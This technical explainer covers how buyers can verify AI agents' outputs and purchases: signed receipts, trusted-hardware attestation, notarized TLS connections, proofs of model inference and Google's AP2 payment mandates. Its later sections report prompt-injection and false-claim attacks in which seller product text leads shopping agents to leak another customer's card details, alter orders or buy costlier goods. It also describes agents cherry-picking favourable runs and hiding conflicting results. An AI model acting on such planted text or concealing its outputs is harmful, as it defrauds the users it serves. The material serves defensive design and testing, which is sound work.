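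The damage from a stolen key depends on what it signs. In PCM, one key signs messages, grants of authority and log checkpoints, so a thief could forge all three. If receivers require witnesses, forged checkpoints become much harder to pass off, but witnesses do not sign messages or grants. Ghosh plans a separate key for those.

### Signatures that quantum computers may break

Receipts may have to outlast the signature schemes that protect them. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge the Ed25519 and ECDSA signatures that most of these designs use. The hashes would be less vulnerable, as Farley estimates that a quantum computer would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a message that matches a given SHA-256 digest. The draft therefore leaves the hash chains unchanged and recommends ML-DSA-65, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, for new systems. A chain can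 contain both kinds of signature, so a gateway can switch without starting a new chain.

Switching does not protect existing receipts. Once anyone can forge Ed25519 signatures, an old signature no longer shows who signed a receipt. But if a log included the receipt before then, and a quantum-resistant signature protects the log's checkpoint, the manufacturer can still show that the receipt is not a later forgery. PCM's reference implementation supports this by letting a log require a second, quantum-resistant signature on every checkpoint, but messages and grants do not get one.

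Sahu's format allows a second signature on each receipt, in extra fields that older software ignores. Under the draft, software that supports the second scheme must reject a receipt if those fields are incomplete. An attacker who could forge Ed25519 signatures might remove all of those fields and sign the whole chain again. To detect this, the verifier needs evidence from another source that the gateway always used two signatures.

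## Evidence of where an output came from

For its $100, the manufacturer gets one word from the checking agent, "compatible". A signed receipt can prove that the agent sent this word, but not that the agreed program or model produced it. The company behind the agent could have used a smaller model than it promised, left out the last pages of the data sheet, or reused its answer to a similar request. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists all three among the ways a provider can save money without its customers noticing.

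If the program always gives the same output for the same input, the manufacturer could have someone run it again to check the output. Otherwise, the manufacturer needs evidence from the original run, which can come from the processor, a witness to the connection with the model's server, or a mathematical proof.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area isolated from the rest of the computer, including the operating system, and from the computer's owner. Intel and AMD build TEEs into server processors, and Nvidia offers them on GPUs that run AI models, such as the H100.

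When the program starts, the hardware hashes its code. The resulting digest is the program's measurement. The program can then request an attestation, which the hardware signs with a key that the chip maker has certified:

*A* = Sign(*sk*_chip, (*measurement*, *data*))

The program chooses the contents of the data field, which holds 64 bytes on Intel's and AMD's chips. For the compatibility check, it should insert a digest of everything the attestation has to cover:

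*data* = SHA-256(JCS(*domain*, H(*request*), H(*output*), *n*, *pk*))

Here *n* is a nonce from the manufacturer, and *pk* is the checking agent's public key. The check then takes four steps:

1. The manufacturer sends the data sheet, the controller specifications and a new nonce.
2. The program compares the documents inside the TEE, computes the digest and requests an attestation.
3. The agent returns the answer with the attestation.
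4. The manufacturer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, compares the measurement with that of the agreed program, and recomputes the digest.

If the program left the data field empty, the attestation would show only that the agreed program had once run on a genuine chip. The company could run the program once, keep the attestation and attach it to every later answer it sold, including answers it had made up.

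A partial digest would still allow fraud. If it left out the output, the company could get the result "incompatible" and attach its attestation to the word "compatible". If it left out the request, the company could use the attestation from another customer whose sensors did match. As in a signed request, the nonce stops the company from selling the same run twice, and the public key stops a rival from claiming the work.

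The program also has to compute the digest from the documents it compared. If it accepted a digest from outside, the company could invent a request and an output, hash them, and get a genuine attestation for a comparison that never happened. The manufacturer, or an expert it trusts, therefore has to read the program's source code and confirm that compiling it gives the expected measurement. If the program loads a model from disk after it starts, the measurement may not cover the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. In that case, the program also has to hash the weights and add their digest to the data field, because otherwise a smaller model could run under the same measurement.

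This evidence adds little running time. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach et al., 2025) estimates that a program takes 1 to 1.3 times as long to run in a TEE as it does normally. An agent that answers many requests doesn't need a new attestation for each answer. Its program can create a key pair inside the TEE, put the public key into one attestation, and sign every later answer with the private key. Each signature then has to cover the request, the output and the nonce.

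### When the seller owns the processor

Anyone who extracts a chip's attestation key can sign an attestation for any program, including one that never ran. The forgery passes all the manufacturer's checks until the manufacturer revokes the key.

In October 2025, university researchers published two physical attacks on processors, WireTap and TEE.fail. They put a small device between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The chips always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way, and the researchers used these repetitions to work out secret keys. The equipment cost less than $1,000. WireTap worked against Intel's older SGX technology, while TEE.fail also affected newer Intel and AMD systems and the attestation of Nvidia GPUs that depend on them. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks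 of this kind.

That reply may satisfy a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and mainly fears hackers. It is less reassuring if the checking agent's company owns the computer, because the manufacturer wants to check that company, and it has physical access to the machine. The manufacturer could insist that the program run in the data center of a cloud provider with no stake in the result. It would then also need evidence of the computer's location, because an ordinary attestation does not show where the chip is.

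Song objects that attestation from trusted hardware ties a service to particular GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

### A witness to the connection

The checking agent may not run a model itself. Many agents send requests over the internet to a model provider, whose server returns the answer without an attestation. The agent could save a record of the connection, but it would not convince the manufacturer.

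TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, does not by itself let an agent prove to others what a server sent it. The server signs some data at the start of a connection to prove its identity, but it does not sign the messages it sends afterwards. Both sides use shared session keys to encrypt those messages and protect them from changes. Because the agent has the same keys as the server, it can write a reply that looks exactly like one from the server.

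TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, prevents this by splitting the agent's side of the connection between the agent and a third party, the notary:

1. The agent and the notary open the connection together. Each holds only part of the session keys, and they compute the encryption jointly without showing each other their parts.
2. The agent sends its request and receives the reply. The notary sees neither in readable form.
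3. The notary signs a commitment to the data that passed through the connection.
4. The agent shows the manufacturer the request and the reply but hides the password for its account. The manufacturer checks them against the notary's signature and the server's certificate.

The server needs no changes, because to the server this is an ordinary connection.

The manufacturer has to trust the notary not to collude with the agent, because together they would have the complete session keys and could forge any reply. The manufacturer should therefore choose the notary, since one run by the checking agent's company would prove nothing. Grigor and colleagues suggest using an independent organization, dividing the role among several parties, or running the notary in a TEE. In their tests, the TEE increased the total time for a 32-message conversation from 136 to 152 seconds.

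The manufacturer also has to trust the model provider. The notary's signature shows that a particular server sent the reply, but not which model produced it. If the provider quietly switched to a smaller model during busy hours, the evidence would look the same.

A TEE can also replace the notary by forwarding the messages and attesting to them. Such a TEE proxy is faster, but it has access to the unencrypted messages, including passwords. Grigor and colleagues therefore recommend it for public data such as market prices.

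### When is an output authentic?

Grigor and colleagues define an agent *A* as a model, which they call the core, and a set of tools. An execution trace τ lists what the model wrote at each step, what it sent to the tools and what they returned. A text *m* is authentic if it belongs to the set

*L*_A = {*m* : some valid trace τ of *A* contains *m* as an output or a tool input}

The evidence is sound if no attacker with realistic computing power can get an inauthentic text accepted, except with negligible probability:

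Pr[*m* ∉ *L*_A and Verify(*m*, π) = 1] ≤ negl(λ)

The security parameter λ stands for the strength of the cryptography, such as the length of the keys.

This definition is too permissive for the sensor purchase. It requires only that some valid trace contain the text, and a model will write "compatible" if asked to. A footnote adds that the text must come from an actual run, but a run on the wrong data sheet would still qualify. The manufacturer therefore has to see the request in the notarized record and confirm that it contains the right documents.

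Grigor and colleagues propose an Agent Identity Document that specifies how to check an agent. It lists the model, the server's address, the tools and the method of verifying each one, including the notary's public key. The agent's identifier is the hash of this document, so the company cannot name a different model or notary without changing the identifier.

An agent can combine several kinds of evidence, for example a notary for the model and a TEE proxy for market prices. The paper proves that the combination is sound against attackers that every part can withstand:

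Adv_A = Adv_core ∩ Adv_tool 1 ∩ Adv_tool 2 ∩ …

Each Adv is the set of attackers that one kind of evidence can withstand. Adding a tool can therefore weaken the guarantee but never strengthen it. Someone who bribes the notary can forge the model's answer even if the TEE is secure.

The design does not check whether evidence is fresh, so the manufacturer should require a new nonce in the agent's request to the model. But a nonce does not stop the agent from asking repeatedly. If the model answers "compatible" in one of ten attempts on average, an agent that asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting that answer at least once. It can then present that record and withhold the others.

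### What a notary costs

The tests used requests of 500 bytes and replies of about a kilobyte:

| Model | Direct | TEE proxy | Notary, first message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |

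The notarized connection became slower because the agent had to send the whole conversation again with each message. The size of the model made little difference. Grigor and colleagues describe the overhead as typically less than threefold, but by the 32nd message only one of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was below that level. A compatibility check needs only one message, so the delay would be short.

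Size is a bigger obstacle. The notaries the researchers set up could handle 64 kilobytes in each direction, and the public notary could handle only 4 kilobytes of outgoing data. The text of a short data sheet might fit into 64 kilobytes, but a PDF with drawings usually would not.

The researchers also built a trading agent that uses a notary for its model and a TEE proxy for market data. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model's replies also went through a TEE proxy.

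### Proving that a model gave the answer

A proof of inference shows that a particular model produces a particular output from a particular input. The manufacturer then does not have to trust a chip maker, a notary or the company that ran the model. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a proof system from November 2026, writes the claim as

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*)

where *F* is the model's calculation, *W* its weights, *x* the request, *y* the reply and *r* a seed that determines the model's random choices. The provider publishes a commitment *C*_W to the weights once. Each proof then shows that the equation holds for the weights in *C*_W and for the *x*, *y* and *r* that the manufacturer sees. In Sable, the seed comes from a nonce that the client supplies. Only one reply is valid for each request and nonce, so the provider cannot keep asking until it gets the answer it wants.

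The commitment ties the answers to a particular set of weights, but it doesn't show which named model those weights belong to. If the weights are public, as with the Qwen models Solberg tested, anyone can compute *C*_W from them and check that it matches the commitment. If they are secret, the manufacturer can be sure only that every answer came from the same weights.

A proof of inference does not identify who made it. The manufacturer can tie the proof to the checking agent by deriving the nonce from a random number and the agent's public key.

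Models normally calculate with rounded decimal numbers, and the result can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because each addition rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. Graphics processors change the order depending on their workload, so the same request can lead to different replies. Sable therefore uses a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers and has a fixed rule for every rounding step.

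The provider has to use this version for its answers too, and it differs somewhat from the original. On a standard set of texts, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original in 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored at most 1.7 percentage points lower than the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

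### How to check billions of multiplications

Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and every entry in the result is a long sum of products. A method called sumcheck lets the verifier check such a sum without calculating it. Suppose the provider claims that the values of a polynomial *f*, added up over all combinations of zeros and ones, give *v*:

Σ *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ) = *v*

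The provider leaves the first variable open, adds up the rest and sends the result, a polynomial in one variable:

*g*₁(*X*) = Σ *f*(*X*, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

The verifier checks that *g*₁(0) + *g*₁(1) = *v* and chooses a random number *r*₁. The provider must then prove that the remaining sum, which has one fewer variable, equals *g*₁(*r*₁). For a sum of a million terms, 20 such rounds leave a single value of *f*, which the verifier checks using the commitments.

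If *v* is wrong, the provider has to send a wrong *g*₁ to pass the first check. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree on at most *d* points, and Sable chooses *r*₁ from about 2¹²⁴ numbers, so the wrong polynomial almost certainly gives a wrong value at *r*₁. The provider must then defend another false claim in the next round. In practice, both sides derive the random numbers from a hash of the proof so far, so the manufacturer can check the proof later without contacting the provider.

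For speed, Sable does these calculations modulo the prime 2,130,706,433. In this arithmetic, 5 and 2,130,706,438 count as the same number, which could let a provider replace an intermediate result with a wrong one. The proof therefore also shows that the numbers in each step are too small for this to happen.

### Proving times in 2026

Sable proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. This is 41 to 50 times as long as processing the tokens without a proof. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents, which is no obstacle for a $100 check.

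Anthropic released its own system, FlashProve, in the same month. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) names secret model substitution by routing services and tampering by attackers as reasons to develop such proofs. Solberg compares the two systems:

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, about 32 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion |
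| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 111 tokens per second, in batches of 24 texts |
| Size of a proof | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens | About 18.8 MB |
| Keeps the weights secret | No | Yes |
| What a proof covers | The whole reply, including random choices | One token by default |

FlashProve's default of 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words, would be enough if the manufacturer reduced both documents to a short list of specifications and the model answered only "yes" or "no". Sable has room for much longer documents, but each proof reveals a little about the model's weights. Someone could reconstruct the weights after about 19,000 proofs, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. Checking a 4,096-token proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

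Much longer proving times are still in circulation. In January 2025, *TopLoc* (2025) estimated that proving a reply of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days. By March 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) had measured 388 seconds for zkLLM, an older system, on a model with seven billion parameters. Proving time still depends heavily on hardware and software. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reported 526 seconds on ordinary processors to prove a text of only 16 tokens for GPT-2 Large, a model about forty times smaller than Qwen2.5-32B.

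### Checking only a sample

Some designs avoid proving the whole calculation. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to all the intermediate results in 5.8 milliseconds, then opens only those along one path through the model. The proof is about 3.4 megabytes and reveals the weights along that path.

Song's FlashProve-Next checks random samples of the model's ordinary floating-point computation. It accepts small deviations that rounding can explain, so the provider does not need an integer version of that computation.

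By default, the design is meant to catch a provider that did at least half of the work incorrectly. Each sample then has at most a 50% chance of missing the errors, so the chance that 105 samples all miss them is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that tried 2⁶⁴ different versions of its proof would succeed with a probability of at most 2⁻⁴¹. If a provider did only a tenth of the work incorrectly, reaching the same 2⁻¹⁰⁵ bound would take 691 samples.

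This works against a provider that saves money by using a smaller model for the whole reply. But the checking agent could instead run the right model, get a page of reasoning that ends in "incompatible", and change that one word. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from what the design guarantees to catch.

Sampling has also not yet made proofs fast. Song's prototype took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, although its proof was only 8 MiB.

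### Chaining proofs over several turns

The checking agent might need several turns, for example to read the data sheet, look up the controller and compare the two. Separate proofs for each turn would not show that the turns belonged together or came in the right order. Lin and colleagues' Binding Agent ID, which identifies an agent by a commitment to its program, therefore links the proofs.

The agent's program runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that executes an ordinary program and proves that it ran correctly. In turn *t*, the program starts from the state that the previous turn left behind and also verifies the previous proof. A valid proof for one turn therefore implies a valid proof for the turn before:

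Verify(π_t) = 1 ⇒ Verify(π_{t−1}) = 1

The manufacturer has to check only the last proof. As with a hash chain of receipts, swapping or removing turns in the middle breaks the chain, but leaving out turns at the end does not. The agent could therefore present a match from its second turn and omit a conflict it found in the third.

On a laptop-class Apple M1 processor, each turn took 38 to 40 seconds to prove, after about 46 seconds for checking the owner's face and the agent's configuration. Verifying the third turn's proof took 93 milliseconds. According to the paper's appendix, proof size is constant, but the measured proofs grew by about 250 kilobytes per turn, from 737 kilobytes after the first to 1,236 after the third. At that rate, a proof after 100 turns would be about 25 megabytes.

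These proofs cover the program that calls the model, not the model's own calculation. The model's reply arrives over TLS, and the program checks the server's certificate and decrypts the reply inside the proof. Lin and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to break TLS to insert a false reply. But the agent supplies the session keys, and the design as described has no notary, so the agent could encrypt an invented reply with those keys and still pass the certificate check and all the others. A notary would prevent this, but the manufacturer would then have to trust the notary.

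### Choosing between the three methods

| Method | What it shows | Whom the manufacturer has to trust | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | A particular program produced this output from this request | The chip maker and everyone with physical access to the computer | 1 to 1.3 times the normal running time |
| Notarized connection | A particular server sent this reply to this request | The notary and the server's operator | 1.2 to 1.8 times the normal time for a first message, and 1.9 to 7.9 times by the 32nd |
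| Proof of inference | The committed model produces this output from this request | The designers and programmers of the proof system | With Sable, 41 to 50 times the normal computing time, or 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens |

For the compatibility check, a notary is the easiest choice if the agent uses a commercial model, because the model provider does not have to cooperate. If the agent runs a public model on its own computer, a proof of inference avoids the problem of physical access but still depends on correct software. Anthropic's researchers used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove FlashProve's protocol secure, but they only tested the programs that implement it.

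### A genuine answer can still be wrong

None of these methods shows that the sensors are compatible. A model may misread a 5-volt output as 3.3 volts, and a proof would show only that the model made this mistake. The agreed program may compare voltages and connectors but not the sensors' data format. The sensor seller could also hide an instruction in the data sheet telling the model to answer "compatible". The attestation, notarized record or proof would still be genuine, because the agreed model did give that answer to that document.

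To find out how often the model is right, the manufacturer has to test it on sensors already known to be compatible or incompatible. An attestation that covers the weights, or a proof of inference, can then show that the output came from the same model the manufacturer tested.

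## Signed purchase mandates and their use in a dispute

After a positive compatibility result, the purchasing agent must give the seller evidence that it may buy these sensors, and give the company that holds the manufacturer's card evidence that it may pay for them. AP2 provides a signed mandate for each. Google published version 0.2 of AP2 in April 2026, and according to Splunk's *The Agent Economy*, the protocol is now governed by the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards.

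### Who does what in the sensor purchase

AP2 divides a purchase among five roles:

| Role | In the sensor purchase | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping Agent | The purchasing agent | Finds the sensors, puts the order together and presents the mandates |
| Merchant | The sensor seller | Signs the final order and checks that the agent may buy it |
| Credential Provider | The company that holds the manufacturer's card details, such as its bank | Checks that the agent may pay, then releases a payment credential |
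| Merchant Payment Processor | The company that collects card payments for the seller | Checks that the credential belongs to this order and takes the payment |
| Trusted Surface | The approval screen on the purchasing manager's phone | Displays the mandates and obtains the manager's consent |

One company can fill several roles in AP2. The Trusted Surface must not use a language model. The seller, the credential provider and the processor may use one to communicate, but their checks must run in ordinary, predictable code. AP2 is designed for a shopping agent that uses a language model and may be an attacker.

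If the agent also bought the $100 compatibility check through AP2, that purchase would need its own mandates, with the checking agent's company as the merchant. Version 0.2 of AP2 does not specify how one shopping agent can pass its mandates to another, so it does not cover a purchasing agent that delegates the buying to a subagent.

### One hash for the order and the payment

When the agent has chosen the sensors, the seller signs a checkout for 40 of model A at $1,840. The agent hashes it:

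*c* = H(*signed checkout*)

The agent then prepares two mandates that both contain *c*. The Checkout Mandate authorizes the purchase and goes to the seller with the checkout. The Payment Mandate authorizes the payment and goes to the credential provider and, in some cases, the card network. If someone tried to use the Payment Mandate for an order of laptops, the hash of that order's checkout would not match *c*.

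Each mandate gets a signed receipt, the Checkout Receipt from the seller and the Payment Receipt from the payment processor. A receipt contains the hash of the mandate it answers:

*reference*₁ = H(*Checkout Mandate*)

*reference*₂ = H(*Payment Mandate*)

A receipt can also record a refusal. If the order breaks one of the manufacturer's limits, the seller has to return a receipt with the error, so the agent cannot later claim that the seller never answered.

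### Buying with and without the manager

AP2's *Glossary* distinguishes closed mandates, which are tied to one action, from open mandates, which set limits for a future action. If the purchasing manager is present, only closed mandates are needed. The manager sees the final order for $1,840 on the Trusted Surface and approves it. According to AP2, an ordinary web checkout can often serve the same purpose.

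If the manager is away when the agent finds the sensors, the purchase takes six steps:

1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate for 40 model A sensors and an open Payment Mandate for up to $2,000. Both contain the agent's public key and expire on Friday.
2. The Trusted Surface displays the limits. The manager approves them, which produces the signed open mandates, and leaves.
3. The agent finds the seller, which signs the checkout.
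4. The agent creates the two closed mandates for this checkout and signs them with its own key.
5. The credential provider receives the open and closed Payment Mandates, compares the payment with the limits and releases the payment credential.
6. The seller receives the credential with the open and closed Checkout Mandates, compares the order with the limits and has its processor take the payment.

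The seller does not have to see the $2,000 ceiling, because the ceiling is in the open Payment Mandate.

The manufacturer can sign an open mandate itself, but AP2 also lets sellers and credential providers accept one signed by an agent provider they trust. In a dispute between the manufacturer and its agent provider, the evidence of the manufacturer's consent could then be the agent provider's own statement.

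AP2 forbids the agent to reuse an open mandate unless it has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. Without this rule, the agent could order sensors for $1,840 from each of two sellers, and both orders would be within the $2,000 ceiling. But the rule relies on the agent to comply, and AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker. Neither seller would see the other's order, but the credential provider would see both payments, so it is best placed to refuse the second.

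Papers on earlier versions of AP2, and some later papers, use different names for the mandates. In *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), an intent mandate records what the user asked for, a cart mandate records the basket the user approved, and a payment mandate carries the authorization to the payment side. The intent mandate roughly corresponds to the open mandates, and the cart mandate to the closed Checkout Mandate.

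### Checking the evidence when the wrong sensors arrive

On Friday, the manufacturer opens the box and finds 40 model B sensors. Anyone who reviews the purchase under AP2 has to make five checks in this order:

1. Verify the Checkout Mandate under the seller's rules. This includes its signatures, the hash of the checkout and every limit in the open mandate.
2. Compute the hash of the signed checkout independently.
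3. Compare the reference in the Checkout Receipt with the hash of the closed Checkout Mandate.
4. Verify the Payment Mandate under the payment processor's rules, using the hash from the Checkout Mandate.
5. Compare the reference in the Payment Receipt with the hash of the closed Payment Mandate.

If all five succeed, AP2 allows the mandates to serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". The result depends on where the purchase went wrong:

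| What happened | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|
| The seller signed a checkout for model A and shipped model B | All checks succeed, and the checkout proves that the seller promised model A |
| The open mandate required model A, but the seller signed and accepted a checkout for model B | Check 1 fails, and the seller should have refused the order |
| The open mandate said only "40 sensors", and the checkout named model B | All checks succeed, because the agent stayed within its limits |
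| The manager was present and approved a checkout for model B | All checks succeed, and the mandate is evidence against the manufacturer |
| Someone changed the model in the stored checkout afterwards | The hash no longer matches |
| The Payment Receipt belongs to another purchase | Check 5 fails |

Every check can therefore pass even if the seller was dishonest, the mandate was badly drafted or the manager was careless. The reviewer has to read the checkout and the limits to tell these cases apart. To show that the seller shipped the wrong model, the manufacturer also needs evidence of what was in the box. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026), a paper on online fashion shopping, notes that AP2 does not specify whether the delivered product matches the one described.

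Check 4 can miss a payment above the $2,000 ceiling, because the processor's rules require only that the payment credential fit the checkout. The credential provider is responsible for comparing the payment with the ceiling, but the list for disputes does not include the credential provider's rules. Someone who followed the list literally could therefore approve the evidence for a $2,500 payment. A careful reviewer would also repeat the credential provider's checks.

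### Evidence that may be missing

AP2 does not specify how long the parties must keep the evidence, how a reviewer can obtain it, how to use it to decide a dispute, or who bears the loss. One of its stated aims is to provide evidence that helps payment networks set their own rules on accountability and liability.

Different parties also hold different parts of the evidence. The agent and the seller have the Checkout Mandate. The agent, the credential provider, the processor and possibly the card network have the Payment Mandate. If the manufacturer complains to its bank, the bank can find the amount and *c* in its own files, but it needs the agent provider or the seller to supply the order, and either might prefer not to. The bank cannot reconstruct the order from *c*, because the randomness that hides the order also prevents the bank from testing guesses. The manufacturer can avoid this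 problem by having the agent send it copies of all the mandates and receipts at the time of purchase.

AP2's specification suggests that a later version could let reviewers request the Checkout Mandate automatically, using *c* as the reference number. This would make retrieval easier, but would not help if both holders had deleted their copies.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of AP2 published in August, describes further gaps. A party may be legally required to delete personal data that is needed as evidence in a dispute. A reviewer may be unable to verify an old signature after the seller has replaced its key. On a marketplace, the mandates may name the marketplace but not the seller that set the price and shipped the goods. The manufacturer could then prove that it ordered model A, but not which seller sent model B.

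### Does a signed mandate prove intent?

AP2's documentation requires transactions to rest on "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent from all parties". Non-repudiable means the signer cannot credibly deny having signed. The documentation presents this requirement as an answer to agents that misunderstand their instructions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol AP2* repeats the claim that mandates ensure proof of intent.

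A signature can show that the manager approved a text, but the agent wrote that text, and AP2 does not cover how the agent turns the manager's request into the contents of a mandate. In the shirt example, Fortune suggests translating the request into limits such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase" and showing them to the user before the agent starts. AP2's Trusted Surface also gives the manager a chance to catch a bad translation. It offers less protection against a bad choice of product, because the manager sees the chosen sensor but not why the agent chose it.

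Sellers can influence that choice. The agent has to read their product descriptions, and its language model may act on a sentence written for the model rather than for customers. This is a form of prompt injection. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Gupta, 2026) tested such attacks on AP2 in January 2026, using ten trials of one task, buying basketball shoes.

A much larger study followed in September. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested AP2's unmodified sample software, version 0.2. They assumed that the user, the agent and the credential provider were honest, and that the seller was a registered merchant who could write anything in a product description. The attacks fall into three classes:

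| Class | What it could do in the sensor purchase | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Credential attack | The agent retrieves another customer's payment details | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Order attack | The agent adds a cable nobody asked for, accepts a higher price or pays someone else | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Selection attack | The agent buys sensors for $1,990 because the seller falsely claims that those for $1,840 have been discontinued | 66 of 90 (73.3%) |

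The credential and order attacks use instructions, which a model can learn to distrust, but the selection attack uses only a false factual claim. The resulting order lists a real product at its advertised price, so every signature and hash is correct.

The percentages for the credential and order attacks come from tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the default model in AP2's sample agents. The percentage for the selection attack comes from its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On the older model, the selection attack succeeded in only 23.3% of trials.

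The researchers also improved the wording of the attacks over three rounds. The success rate rose from 32% to 60% to 90% for the credential attack, and from 14% to 34% to 56% for the order attack. The final rates therefore apply to a seller who can practice on the same model. The tests involved no human subjects, so they do not show how many buyers would have noticed the problem before approving the order.

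### Which models believe the seller

Changing the model helps only sometimes. The selection attack succeeded against all 17 Google models tested, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. Larger models were not safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the false claim in 61.9% of trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 67.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 41.1%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 1.2%. It typically asked the seller about availability, suggested another product or declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand.

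In a separate test with 27 models from six organizations, a false claim about a product succeeded in 71.8% of trials. Only Claude Opus 5 (0%) and Moonshot's Kimi K3 (3.1%) largely resisted it. Models that ignore a seller's instructions may still act on its false claims. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed an instruction to favor a product in 7 of 90 trials (7.8%), but acted on a false claim in 9 of 32 (28.1%). The scenarios were not identical, so the comparison is approximate.

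The problem also occurs outside AP2. Louck and colleagues ran the selection attack on two other systems for shopping agents, where it succeeded in 30 of 30 and 29 of 30 trials. Without the false claim, neither system chose the more expensive product in any trial.

Google's own consumer assistant also failed when it read the false claim on a web page, which is how a shopping agent gets its product information. It accepted the claim in all twelve of those trials, but rejected the same sentence in all eight trials where the researchers pasted it into the chat. The assistant's premium version identified the sentence as a test of its resistance to manipulation in one trial, but accepted the claim in 11 of the other 12.

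### What A-VIP blocks and what it only flags

Louck and colleagues propose A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection), a defense that restricts what a manipulated agent can do instead of trying to recognize suspicious text.

A-VIP defends against the credential attack by not letting the agent name the customer. In AP2's sample software, the agent requests payment details by supplying an email address, which can be someone else's. With A-VIP, the agent supplies only its current session number, and the credential provider looks up which customer the session belongs to. The agent then receives a single-use token tied to that session, the order and the seller.

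To stop the order attack, A-VIP saves a copy of the product listing when the agent displays it to the user. It compares the order with that copy and rejects the order if it has an unlisted item, a changed price, an excess quantity, a total that doesn't add up, or a payee other than the merchant that displayed the product. In the tests, these checks caught all seven kinds of manipulated order and rejected no legitimate ones. The checks depend on a trustworthy copy, so ordinary code around the model has to save it, rather than the model itself, which the seller is trying to manipulate.

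The same checks accepted all 68 orders from successful selection attacks, because those orders matched the listing. A-VIP can only flag such an order, which it does by asking for confirmation when the user has not set a budget and the agent chooses something more expensive than the cheapest suitable product. This rule flagged all 68 orders, but the test guaranteed that result because every promoted product cost more than the alternative.

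The rule also interrupts legitimate purchases. In 24 harmless cases where the more expensive product was the right one, A-VIP required confirmation in all 16 without a budget and in none of the eight with one. Louck and colleagues conclude that setting a budget removes the interruptions without weakening the protection, but that is true only if the budget is tight. Under the rule as they describe it, the manufacturer's $2,000 ceiling would count as permission to spend up to that amount, so a seller could move the agent from the $1,840 sensors to the $1,990 ones without triggering a confirmation request.

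A-VIP also scans product descriptions for suspicious wording, but only as a secondary protection. The scanner wrongly flagged 12% of harmless texts in a demanding test. Attackers who could see its results and try again got 79% of their order attacks past it.

### Can limits contain the damage?

AP2's security document calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" but argues that the limits in open mandates keep the worst possible damage "strictly bounded". If the manufacturer signs a ceiling of $2,000, a manipulated agent should be unable to get a $5,000 payment approved.

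This requires someone to set the limits. AP2 comes with two sample shopping agents. The one for purchases with the user present creates both mandates without limits, and AP2's software finds no violations when the list of limits is empty. The one for purchases without the user present sets a price range and a list of permitted payees.

The missing limits matter less when the user is present, because the user can inspect the final order. But the manager would see 40 sensors at their advertised price of $1,990, and nothing in the order would show that the cheaper ones were still available. The credential attack happens before any order exists, so no limit in a mandate can prevent it.

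Louck and colleagues tested how much the limits would have helped by applying a payee list and a price ceiling to manipulated orders from 27 models:

| Manipulation | Orders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to a different payee | 634 | The payee list rejected all of them |
| Price raised from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A ceiling at the original price rejected all of them |
| Extra item without a higher total | 597 | The ceiling accepted all of them |
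| More expensive product | 567 | A tight ceiling rejected all of them, but a generous one would not |

Limits therefore work well against wrong payees and excessive prices, but they do little to ensure that the buyer gets the right product. The manufacturer could stay within the ceiling and still spend $1,840 on sensors it cannot use.

A seller may also influence the limits themselves. In a demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a user wants a camera for at most $50. An earlier update has weakened the agent's check on the mandates it drafts. After reading the seller's terms, the agent concludes that it needs a reserve and drafts an open Payment Mandate for up to $80 with no restriction on the payee. The approval screen describes the extra $30 as a reserve for the checkout, and the user agrees. The seller then charges $80, and every check succeeds because the payment is within the signed limit.

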